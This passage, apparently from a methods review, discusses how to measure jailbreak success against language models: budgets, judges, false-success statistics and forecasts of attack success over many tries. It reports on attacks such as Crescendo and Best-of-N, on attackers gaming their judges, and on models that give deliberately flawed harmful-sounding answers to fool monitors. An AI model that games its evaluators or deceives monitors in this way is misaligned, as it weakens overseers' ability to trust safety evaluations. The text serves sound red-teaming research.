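"Refinement" here means only the repair of a failed message, so this result does not show that feedback matters little. Using the last reply to write the next message, which is refinement in the usual wider sense, counts as prompt generation. Crescendo and X-Teaming both generate messages this way, while the other three attacks plan theirs before the conversation starts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this difference may be why the first two did better. The ranking of the parts also comes from a single starting point, so a part that adds little to Crescendo might add more to a weaker attack.

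### Which behaviours to test

A poor list of requests can make a test unreliable. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) examined the lists researchers were using and found many near-duplicates. In AdvBench, a popular list, 24 of the 520 requests were for bomb-making instructions. Other lists included questions that nobody could answer from the information given, so they could never produce a real success. They also included questions that models answer without a jailbreak, which would be counted as successful jailbreaks every time.

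Their own list has 313 requests in six categories. The leading models of the time refused all of them, and a person with internet access could write a good answer to any of them within an hour. That makes replies easy to check, but it also means the list measures a model's willingness to help more than its ability to supply rare expertise.

An evaluator can find the requests a model already answers by first sending each one in plain form, without an attack. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, complied with 24% of plain requests. Two of the attacks they tried on it had success rates of 34%, only 10 percentage points above that baseline.

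A longer list of requests lets the test detect smaller differences. Zhang and colleagues used 159 behaviours from HarmBench, which gives a success rate near 75% a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 requests, which gives a rate near 50% a margin of about fourteen points. When Zhang and colleagues cut Crescendo's budget on GPT-4o, its success rate rose from 74.2% to 79.3%, a change that chance could easily produce.

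Some behaviours are also much harder to judge than others. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges against human labels, found that keeping only the 41 most consistently judged behaviours out of 100 raised the judges' average accuracy from below 60% to 70%. Some of that gain probably comes from picking the best behaviours after seeing the results. Subtle propaganda is presumably harder to recognise than explicit violence, so a list trimmed this way may leave out harms that matter.

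### The bare model or the whole product

Testing a model without added filters shows what its training achieved. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared defences built into Llama-3-8B and added no filters, so any refusal came from the model itself. Testing the whole product, including its filters, shows what a customer could obtain.

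Evaluators often can't separate a commercial model's behavior from the effect of its filters, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this applies to their own figures. If a developer attributes a low attack success rate to the model itself and then releases it with a weaker filter, the rate may rise even though the model hasn't changed.

Test results also depend on how the user accesses the model. The testers in the study by Li, Han and colleagues used a chat window, where they could neither edit the model's earlier replies nor write the opening of its next one. Some programming interfaces allow both. A test that includes these abilities overstates what chat users can do, while one that leaves them out understates what developers with programming access can do.

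Providers sometimes suspend accounts that send harmful requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly for this reason, because an interrupted run may lose more of some kinds of request than others. In a product test, though, interrupted conversations are results worth keeping, because they show how far a persistent user got before the provider intervened.

### Human testers

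Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced professionals to attack four defences. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per behaviour and couldn't see anyone else's attempt. If the first tester only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch, and if a reviewer rejected a claimed success, a third tried. GPT-4o then had to confirm each success.

On the three defences that allowed a direct comparison, human attackers succeeded on a larger share of behaviours than six automated attacks combined, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. But all the automated attacks were single-turn, while 92% of the human successes took more than one turn. The gap therefore reflects the use of multiple turns as well as the use of human attackers.

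Later comparisons of human and automated attackers gave mixed results. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), people and an automated search tried to hijack AI agents by planting instructions in material that the agents read, which is a different task from persuading a chatbot. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries. But this compares the combined results of many competitors with a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search.

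*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed a set of AI security challenges in which automated approaches solved 69.5% and manual ones 47.6%. Users chose whether to automate, and only 3–5% did. Those who did may have been more skilled, which could explain the gap.

None of this shows that people are generally better or worse testers than programs. People are most useful when nobody yet knows how a system fails. Programs can repeat the same test on every new version. A developer can use both. In the process that *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes, human testers find the problems, and their prompts become the starting material for automated tests.

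Human testers also need to know the subject. When Li, Han and colleagues tested technical biology questions, their testers, who had no biosecurity experience, struggled to succeed within 30 minutes. Even after the researchers lifted the time limit and let testers choose their questions, the success rate was lower than in the main test. An expert might have done better, so a low rate from non-experts is weak evidence of what a trained biologist could obtain.

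### Simulated users

A simulated user can react to the model's replies, as a human tester does. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) recommends simulated users over human role-play, which is slow and varies from person to person. It also recommends validating the simulated user before relying on its conversations.

That advice seems sound, because simulated users behave differently from real people in ordinary tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike, and showed little realistic frustration, which made the agents look more successful than they were with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran customer-service tasks with participants in the United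 States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users overestimated the agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks, underestimated it on hard ones, and exposed different failures from those that real people met.

Neither study involved restricted content. In a persistence test, the same politeness would probably make the model look safer, because a user who readily accepts "bittersweet" would stop before making a fifth complaint.

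The simulated user's ability also affects the results. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. An evaluator who uses the same simulated user for two years to keep results comparable may therefore record a steady improvement in safety because newer target models are more capable relative to the attacker.

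Some models refuse to play the simulated user. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that safety-trained reasoning models often recognise the task as adversarial and insert disclaimers or refusals into their reasoning. A success rate near zero may then mean only that the simulated user never tried to get the restricted content. Reading a sample of its messages would show whether this happened. The whole test can also be run against a target model with little or no safety training. If the success rate is still close to zero, the fault is in the test.

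Simulated users may also drift from their original request. A reader who can't get the novel's ending may start asking about its setting, and the assistant will answer at length. If the judge sees only the latest question and a helpful reply, the test wrongly records a success. To prevent this in training, *Learning to Attack and Defend* multiplies each message's score by how faithful the message is to the original aim, so a fluent message about something else scores almost nothing. A test can do the same, and its judge should always compare the reply with the original request.

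### Turns, retries and restarts

Zhang and colleagues measure the budget mainly in interactions. An interaction consists of one message to the target, the reply, the verdict on that reply and the decision about what to do next. A turn that needs three retries uses four interactions, so one test with a ten-turn limit can query the model several times as often as another with the same limit.

Each attack ran under two budgets. The larger one followed the attack's original design, with up to 50 interactions per behaviour. The smaller one allowed ten interactions in total, with up to three retries per turn and no restarts. An attack that used every retry would run out of interactions during its third turn.

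Chain of Attack backtracks repeatedly when a conversation isn't working, and X-Teaming restarts with new strategies. On GPT-5, cutting the budget from 50 interactions to ten reduced Chain of Attack's success rate from 81.1% to 45.9% and X-Teaming's from 56.6% to 31.8%, while Crescendo's stayed near 24%. Chain of Attack went from looking more than three times as effective as Crescendo to less than twice as effective.

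In tests on Vicuna by Nguyen and colleagues, the ranking of two attacks reversed when both were allowed five replies. At first, an attack that iteratively rewrites its request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 replies, and a fixed template succeeded on 32% with one. With five replies allowed for each, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the template rose to 66%. The rewriting attack also went from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies wasn't the only change. Still, a tester who saw only the first comparison would have picked the weaker attack for a test with five replies.

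The budget should list restarts separately, because a test with a single strategy can still be a very thorough search if it restarts often. In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran attacks up to 15 times on each behaviour. Repeating one fixed strategy, with only random variation between conversations, eventually worked about as well as using a different prepared strategy each time.

It makes sense to base the budget on what the real user could do. Someone typing into a chat window might try for an afternoon, while someone with a program might send thousands of messages. A three-turn test would miss the first person's successes on turn six, while a test with hundreds of restarts is more representative of the second person. Whatever the limit, an evaluator who records when each success occurred can report the success rate at every smaller budget without further testing, although extrapolating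 to larger budgets takes further assumptions.

### Where to draw the line for success

Zhang and colleagues tested three automated judges taken from the published attacks. Two answer yes or no, and the third scores harmfulness on a five-point scale. When all three judges had to agree, the success rate of Foot-In-The-Door, an attack that builds up from small requests, fell from 86.8% to 17.6% on GPT-4o. X-Teaming's fell only from 87.9% to 72.6%. The next table shows the GPT-5 results after they changed the budget, the judging rule or both.

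| Attack on GPT-5 | Own judge, up to 50 interactions | Own judge, up to 10 | Three judges agree, up to 50 | Three judges agree, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

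Crescendo ranks last in the first column and second in the last column, although its own figures barely change. Foot-In-The-Door drops from second to last. Foot-In-The-Door's own judge seems unusually favorable to it. The judge from Chain of Attack is about as lenient as that judge on other attacks, but it confirmed less than half as many of Foot-In-The-Door's successes.

The stricter figures aren't the true rates either, because requiring every judge to agree discards any real success that one judge misses. Stopping early may also lower these figures. An attack that ends as soon as its own lenient judge accepts an answer can't go on to produce a fuller one that the other judges would accept.

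Judges disagree most about partial compliance. Suppose the assistant reveals that one of the sisters leaves, but not which one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses five levels, from explicit refusal to full compliance, and counts the middle level, a partial answer with significant gaps or caveats, as harmful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also counts partial successes as successes, while Li, Han and colleagues counted only full ones. The reply about the sister would count as a success in the first two studies and a failure in the third. Reporting how many replies fall at each level lets readers choose their own threshold for success, which matters more now that some models are trained to give safe partial answers.

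### Replies that sound harmful but are useless

A reply can also avoid refusing and still be no help. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's refusals 43% of the time. The replies they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They proposed a judge that rates how specific and how convincing a reply is, each from 1 to 5. With $s$ and $c$ for those ratings, and $r$ equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, the score is

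$$\text{score} = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply with the lowest rating for both specificity and convincingness. Nguyen and colleagues count any score above 0.5 as a success. A reply rated 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores exactly 0.5 and fails, but it would succeed with a 3 for specificity.

Souly and colleagues compared this judge and several older ones with human ratings of 1,361 replies. Checking for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1 and tended to rank the 17 jailbreak methods in the wrong order, correlating at −0.39 with the human ranking. Their judge was off by 0.01 on average, and its ranking correlated at 0.85. The refusal check did worse partly because the jailbreaks that got past refusals tended to make the model less capable. Ordinary corrections in a chat may reduce capability less, since they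 needn't garble the request.

Measured success rates still depend heavily on how replies are judged. In the 2026 tests by Nguyen and colleagues, translation attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a check for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a language model using the StrongREJECT instructions. Of 50 final replies from Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) proposes splitting the judgement into simpler tasks designed to avoid false successes, even if they miss some real ones. Its tests covered only single-turn replies.

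### Checking the judge

A judge that agreed well with people on one set of replies can do badly on another. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled 6,642 replies that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed with it on only 1,437, or 22%. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of the same replies. These results show that flagged replies need to be checked again. They don't show that judges are useless in general, because the sample left out everything the first judge had passed as safe, including all the plain refusals that it recognised.

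Part of the problem is that successes are rare. Suppose ten of 10,000 replies are harmful, and a judge flags all ten but also wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. The judge is 99% accurate, but about 100 of the 110 replies it flags are safe.

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) measured the precision and recall of several judges on 596 replies labeled by humans. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are really harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. Three small general-purpose models had a precision of between 0.81 and 0.94 but a recall of only 0.06 to 0.65, so even the best of them missed more than a third of the harmful replies, although better instructions might have helped.

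Putting a refusal sentence in front of harmful text made those three models change a correct verdict in 39% to 88% of cases. This matters for persistence tests because a model under pressure may well apologise first and then answer.

Gao suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. That removes the false successes but doesn't restore the missed ones. The full correction is

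$$\text{true rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

The factor is about 0.86 for the trained classifier. For one of the general models it is 5.4, which would turn a reported 10% into 54%. That correction is too large to rely on, and it would be better to replace the judge. Precision also depends on how common real successes are, so an evaluator has to measure it on replies from the same test.

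For the same reason, an error estimate can look better than it is. For *ATTCK-R* (2026), two doctoral students in cybersecurity labelled 300 conversations, and the researchers kept 279 after discarding contested ones. The researchers estimated that their judge wrongly flagged about 12% of safe conversations and missed about 15% of harmful ones, and that this put the success rate off by only about 2.5 points. The two errors nearly cancel when the true rate is around 44%. With a true rate of 10%, however, the measured rate would be $0.85 \times 10\% + 0.12 \times 90\%$, or about 19%.

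### How small errors add up over many tries

The errors described so far all concern single verdicts. A persistence test collects many verdicts on each request and counts a success if any is positive, so the judge has many chances to be wrong.

Suppose the model never complies, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its safe replies. The chance that the judge gets one reply right is 0.99. If its errors are independent, the chance that it gets 50 in a row right is $0.99^{50}$, or 0.605. So the test reports a false success for 39.5% of requests, as Nguyen and colleagues calculate. In general, for an error rate $f$ and $K$ tries,

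$$P(\text{false success}) = 1 - (1 - f)^K$$

| Judge's error rate on safe replies | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 12% | 12% | 72.1% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |

Real errors are rarely independent. If the judge always misreads one kind of reply, and the model gives the same kind of reply to a request every time, the judge will be wrong on all 50 tries or on none, and the overall figure will stay close to 1%. The calculation therefore shows how bad chance errors can get, and the figure in an actual test will usually be lower.

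To keep false successes below 5% of requests over 50 tries, a judge must wrongly flag no more than about one in a thousand safe replies. Demonstrating that takes roughly 3,000 safe replies judged without a mistake. Having people check the flagged replies is much less work. A test with 159 behaviours and 50 tries each can produce 7,950 replies, but if it stops at the first flagged reply for each behaviour, people have at most 159 to read.

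If the reviewer rejects a flagged reply, the search has to resume, or the test will miss any real success that would have come later. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies per behaviour, because a larger set is more likely to include at least one genuine success.

### When the loop learns to fool the judge

A refinement loop can produce more false successes than this because it builds on whatever scores well, and a reply that the judge mistakes for harmful scores as well as one that is. The error rate therefore rises over successive tries. As an arbitrary example, if it started at 1% and doubled every ten tries, the test would report false successes for 96% of requests after 50 tries instead of 39.5%.

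Researchers have seen automated attackers exploit the way they are scored. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that an early version of Rainbow Teaming, a program that generates varied adversarial prompts, found ways to fool its own evaluator as well as the target model. Its developers switched to a judge that compares replies with one another, which was harder to exploit. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes an automated attacker that had to make a model produce a certain term. It learned to repeat a string many times, because models tend to echo repetition, and earned high scores that did not measure how well the defence worked.

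A rising score is therefore weak evidence that an attack is producing more harmful replies. When *A Coin Flip for Safety* tracked several attacks through their optimisation, people found the replies about equally harmful throughout.

The obvious precaution is to use one judge inside the loop and another to score the final result. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this but acknowledge that they used the same model to guide two of their attacks and score the outcome. A second automated judge may not be enough, because in *A Coin Flip for Safety* judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. The final check therefore needs people who haven't seen the loop's scores.

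Those people may need to be experts. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* found that some leading models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but contain deliberate, subtle mistakes. These answers fooled every output-based monitor the researchers tried, and would presumably fool a layperson too. Whether such an answer counts as a success depends on the purpose of the test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts it because its labels record whether the model tried to comply. A test of how much real help a user could get should not count it, and only someone who knows the subject can spot the mistakes. In the reading-app test, that means someone who has read the novel.

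## Estimating risk over many attempts, and telling feedback from repetition

Testing every request a thousand times takes a thousand times as much compute as a single-shot refusal test, so evaluators usually measure success over as many tries as is practical and use a formula to estimate the success rate over more. Before attributing success to feedback, they also need to know how much repetition alone would produce, which they can estimate with the same formulas.

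### Equally easy requests

ASR@N counts requests, not replies. A request that succeeds once in 50 tries adds as much to ASR@50 as one that succeeds every time.

Suppose that each try at any request has the same chance $p$ of success, and that the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one has no effect on the next. All $N$ tries then fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the formula has the same form as the one for a judge's errors:

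$$\text{ASR@}N = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

The rate rises with every extra try, although the last try is no more effective than the first.

### Requests of varying difficulty

Some requests are harder than others. If request $i$ has its own chance of success $\theta_i$, and there are $K$ requests, ASR@N is the average

$$\text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[1-(1-\theta_i)^N\right]$$

Suppose 10% of requests succeed on the first try. If every request has a 10% chance on each try, ten independent tries raise the rate to 65%. If one request in ten always succeeds and the other nine never do, the rate stays at 10% after ten tries. Both cases give the same result in a single-shot test. For any given one-try rate, ASR@N is highest when all requests are equally difficult, so the simple formula gives an upper limit for independent tries.

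Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, saw the effect of this spread in Llama 2 chat models. Except at the very highest temperatures, the one-try success rate stayed at around 20% when the temperature changed, but the success rate within 49 tries rose with temperature. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, while others went from practically no chance to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries.

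### The Beta model

To calculate ASR@N for requests of varying difficulty, an evaluator needs to know how the chances $\theta_i$ are distributed. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its mean, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, is the one-try success rate. When $\alpha$ is well below 1 and $\beta$ is larger, the distribution is concentrated near zero, so many requests almost never succeed.

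For independent tries, the model gives exactly

$$\text{ASR@}N = 1 - \prod_{j=0}^{N-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}$$

Each factor is the share of the remaining requests that fail on the next try. After $j$ failures, the next try succeeds with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta+j)$. This probability shrinks as $j$ grows because the easy requests have already succeeded and the hard ones remain, not because the target model has changed.

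For large $N$ the product is close to a much simpler expression:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and the ratio is constant for given $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The share of requests that have not yet succeeded therefore falls as a power of $N$.

This example uses the values from a simulation by Feng and colleagues, $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$. The one-try rate is $0.4/4.4$, or about 9%, and the constant is 1.69.

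| Tries | Equal difficulty | Beta model, exact | Beta model, large-N formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | not usable |
| 10 | 61.4% | 40.7% | 32.7% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 73.6% | 73.2% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 89.4% | 89.3% |

If all requests were equally difficult, nearly every one would have succeeded by the hundredth attempt. In the Beta model, more than a quarter have still not succeeded by then, and about a tenth have not succeeded after a thousand attempts.

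The large-N formula is very inaccurate for small $N$, giving −69% for one try. Feng and colleagues correct it by replacing $N$ with $N+\beta+(\alpha-1)/2$, which makes the estimate for ten tries match the exact value of 40.7%.

Making ten times as many tries multiplies the share of holdouts by $10^{-\alpha}$, or about 0.4 in this example, so the share falls faster when $\alpha$ is larger. Feng and colleagues state the reverse in one passage, but their formula contradicts it.

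### Predicting a thousand tries from a hundred

An evaluator limited to $n$ tries per request might estimate each $\theta_i$ as the share of tries that succeeded and put it into the average above. This tends to give too low a figure, because a request with no successes in 100 tries gets an estimate of zero. A request with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per try will usually fail 100 times in a row, yet it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries.

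Feng and colleagues instead look for the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed success counts most likely across all requests together. They then start from the measured rate at $n$ tries and use only $\alpha$ to project it forward:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - (1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

They call this the anchored estimator. If 73% of requests succeed within 100 tries and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the 27% that failed shrink to about $27\% \times 0.4$, or 11%, at 1,000 tries, so the predicted success rate is 89%.

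The researchers tested the anchored estimator with 159 HarmBench requests, three attacks, two target models and two judges. Using 100 tries per request, it predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. The abstract gives both figures. The introduction gives 1.25 for the anchored estimator, but the twelve rows of the results table average 1.66, so the abstract is right.

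Some of the estimator's errors were larger than the average. In the worst case, it predicted 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%. It was too low in nine of the twelve cases and too high in two, so it tends to make models look safer than they are.

Feng and colleagues treat the judge as part of each random try, so their forecasts are for requests the judge flags, which may include false successes. The judge's chance errors therefore add up in the forecast just as they do in a test.

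The study also shows why one-try success rates are a poor basis for choosing which attack to test with. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to a request's letters had a lower success rate than a trained attack model at first, but a higher one by the fifteenth try.

### Whether the curve keeps its shape

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes the attack with random letter changes. Best-of-N sampling means trying a request many times and counting it as a success if any try works. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of requests when asked once in plain form, but Hughes and colleagues obtained restricted content for 78% by trying up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of each. They checked the flagged replies by hand.

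Chance played a large part. When the researchers sent successful prompts again, they worked only about 20% of the time.

The success rates rose along a smooth curve, approximately $-\log(\text{ASR@}N) = aN^{-b}$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. When nearly all requests succeed, this is almost the same as Feng and colleagues' formula, with $b$ in place of $\alpha$. Hughes and colleagues used results from the first 1,000 tries to predict text-attack success at 10,000 tries, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their predictions were consistently too low for the models with the highest final rates.

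*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that no fixed power law exists. In its model, the logarithm of a request's success chance approximately follows a bell curve. This makes extremely resistant requests rarer than in the Beta model, and the exponent rises with the number of tries. In Biroli's data, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries.

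Biroli fitted both statistical models to results from up to 100 tries on two small Qwen language models, then compared their predictions with results from up to 10,000 tries. The new model's estimate of the share of requests the targets still resisted was typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta model's estimate was off by a factor of 1.7 on one target and nearly 2 on the other.

If 2% of requests really still fail, overestimating that share by a factor of two changes the headline success rate only from 98% to 96%. The choice of exponent matters much more for estimating how many tries an attacker would need. Starting from a 73% success rate at 100 tries, a constant exponent of 0.4 predicts 89% at 1,000 tries and 95% at about 6,800. If the exponent averages 0.6 beyond the hundredth try, the prediction at 1,000 tries rises only to 93%, but reaching 95% takes just 1,700 tries.

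A rising exponent would also explain why the forecasts by Feng and colleagues and by Hughes and colleagues tended to be too low, though other errors could have the same effect. Biroli's evidence has weaknesses. Most of the experiments varied the tries by adding noise directly to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the language model, which a chat user can't do, although a smaller check with altered characters also supported Biroli's statistical model. The main judge was also poor, since a human audit found that only 14% of the replies it flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. Biroli's model still predicted better than the Beta model when the stricter judge's labels were used.

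At large $N$, any such curve depends heavily on which requests are on the list. Once all but the hardest request have succeeded, the curve describes only that request. Other researchers had reported an apparent speeding-up at large $N$ as a general law, but Biroli attributes it to this effect.

Both models also assume that every request has some chance of succeeding on each try, so both predict that the success rate will approach 100%. A hundred failures in a row can't confirm that assumption, because they are compatible with any chance from zero to about 3%. If a filter blocks some requests every time, the real curve will level off below 100%. Running the full 1,000 tries on a random sample of the requests that failed all of the first 100 would test the forecast where it is least reliable.

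### Tries that build on one another

These formulas all assume independent tries, and Biroli notes the model does not cover attacks such as PAIR, which revise each prompt after a failure. In a persistent conversation, each message and reply depends on the earlier ones, so the chance of success can change at every turn.

Statisticians handle this with survival analysis, which they also use to study how long patients live or machines last. Let $h_t$ be the chance that a conversation first succeeds on turn $t$, given that it hasn't succeeded before. Then

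$$\text{ASR@}N = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{N}(1-h_t)$$

If every $h_t$ equals $p$, this reduces to the simple formula. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses the approach to measure how long models stick to a correct answer when a user pushes back, and *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses it to find the first unsafe reply in conversations of up to ten turns.

Suppose 100 simulated readers try to get the reading app to reveal the novel's ending, and the provider cuts off 26 of them after the second turn.

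| Turn | Conversations still running | First successes | $h_t$ | Success rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 95 | 19 | 20% | 24% |
| 3 | 50 | 5 | 10% | 31.6% |

Dividing the 29 successes by 100 gives 29%, the readers' success rate against the whole product, including its cutoffs. The survival estimate of 31.6% is for a product that cuts nobody off. It assumes that the interrupted readers were no closer to success than the others, which is doubtful if the provider stopped the most persistent ones.

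When requests vary in difficulty, $h_t$ can fall even if the tries are independent and the target model isn't becoming more resistant, because the easy requests succeed first. In the Beta example, the chance of success falls from 9.1% on the first try to 4.8% on the fifth. Differences in difficulty can't make $h_t$ rise, so if it does, either the user's messages or the model's responses to them must be changing. But $h_t$ can also rise without feedback helping. An attack that always opens with a harmless question has almost no chance of success on turn one, so its $h_t$ will rise even if the user ignores every reply.

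*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) compares test conditions this way, using a regression with a separate baseline for each step and a term for each condition. This allows conditions to be compared among runs that have lasted equally long. However, the survival formula doesn't itself forecast later turns, so measurements from ten turns don't determine what will happen on the fiftieth.

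### What feedback could add

A number-guessing game shows how much feedback can help. One player picks a number from 1 to 100 and the other tries to guess it. If the guesser hears "higher" or "lower" after each wrong guess, they can halve the range each time and never need more than seven guesses. If they hear only "wrong" and avoid repeating themselves, they need about 50 guesses on average. If they forget earlier guesses and pick at random each time, they need 100 on average.

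The player who is told only "wrong" still does twice as well as the one who forgets past attempts. Some of the benefit of persistence may therefore come from not repeating failures rather than from the content of the replies.

A stock refusal is much like "wrong" in the game, while the hint that the last chapter is bittersweet is closer to "higher". Feedback could be less useful in a chat than in the game, because a model's reply may mislead the user about what would have worked, and there may be no wording that works. The game shows what truthful, precise feedback can do, so experiments are needed to measure how much feedback helps against a real model.

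### Gains that repetition could explain

*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) tested an automated attacker that rewrites its request after each failure. The attacker succeeded on 35% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B with one turn and 86% with up to five. Reddy and colleagues attribute the improvement to adaptation and feedback.

If all requests were equally hard, five independent tries with a 35% chance each would have an 88% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.65^5$). The entire gain could therefore have come from repetition.

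It could also have come mostly from feedback. If 35% of the requests always succeeded on an independent try and the rest never did, five such tries would still give 35%, and feedback would account for the other 51 points. If the requests' success rates instead followed a Beta distribution with the same average and $\alpha = 0.4$, five tries would give about 62%. We can't tell from the published figures which is closer to the truth, because the study had no arm with five tries and no feedback.

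Chouldechova and colleagues found the same kind of problem in comparisons between attacks. One study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it used the best of 392 replies per request for its own method and only one reply for the rival. With a 1% chance of success per try, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 98%.

They also added a baseline that another comparison of jailbreak methods had lacked, sending each of 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In the original comparison, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on that model, and most were below 60%. The two sets of results used different judges, and many of the requests were quite mild, so 83% is not a measure of danger. But it does show that an elaborate attack has to beat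 plain repetition before its success can be attributed to its design.

*SEMA-Auto* (2026) applies the argument to conversations. Counting a success on any of $N$ turns gives the attacker $N$ chances, so the fair comparison is with a single-turn attack allowed $N$ tries. *SEMA-Auto* instead judges only the last reply. This allows a comparison with one single-turn try, but ignores successes from earlier turns, which a real user could scroll up and read.

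### The control arm

To find out what feedback adds, an evaluator needs a control arm that differs only in the feedback. Both arms use the same requests, target, attacking model, judge, stopping rule and maximum number of queries to the target. In the control arm, the attacker writes each message without seeing any of the target's replies.

The control should vary the message between attempts. An attacker that reads replies also varies its wording, so comparing it with identical repeats would make gains from variety look like gains from feedback. Hughes and colleagues compared 500 randomly altered copies of each request with 500 identical ones, using no feedback in either case. On GPT-4o, the altered copies succeeded on 56% of requests, 22 times the rate for identical ones.

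In a persistent conversation, the user sees the target's replies and the target's context includes the earlier turns. An experiment with four arms can separate the effects of these two changes.

| | Target sees only the latest message | Target sees the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **User sees no replies** | Fresh wordings in new chats | Messages written in advance, sent in one chat |
| **User sees each reply** | Refinement across new chats | Refinement inside one conversation |

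Comparing results down a column shows what the user gains from feedback, and comparing them across a row shows how much the history matters. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested only the history. When they removed it from their attack, full violations fell by 25.5 points.

The query count has to include retries and withdrawn messages. Zhang and colleagues found only moderate gains from repairing failed messages, and they warn that one attack can outscore another merely because it had a larger search budget. Nguyen and colleagues point out that attacks with equal query counts can still use different amounts of computing power, since an attacking model that studies each reply also uses some of its own.

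Queries to the target are still the most useful thing to hold equal, because each one gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) therefore proposes scoring late successes lower. A success that needed $K$ further queries out of a possible $N$ scores $1 - 0.2(K/N)^2$ instead of 1. In the paper's results for PAIR, the scores fell by exactly a fifth on all three target models. Every success had therefore received the full penalty, and the scores didn't show which successes came early. Reporting the query on which each success occurred is simpler and keeps that information.

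### What controlled comparisons have found

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison, run by OpenAI. An attacking model tried to write text that would make a GPT-5-series model break its standing instructions. In one condition it made independent attempts, and in the other it saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. For the same number of queries, the attacker succeeded more often with feedback, and this advantage grew as the number of queries increased.

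This is good evidence that feedback can work better than repetition, but the attacker got more information than a chat user would. Its tool could return the target's full output, the probabilities of individual tokens and comments from judges, which give more direction for the next attempt than a polite refusal does.

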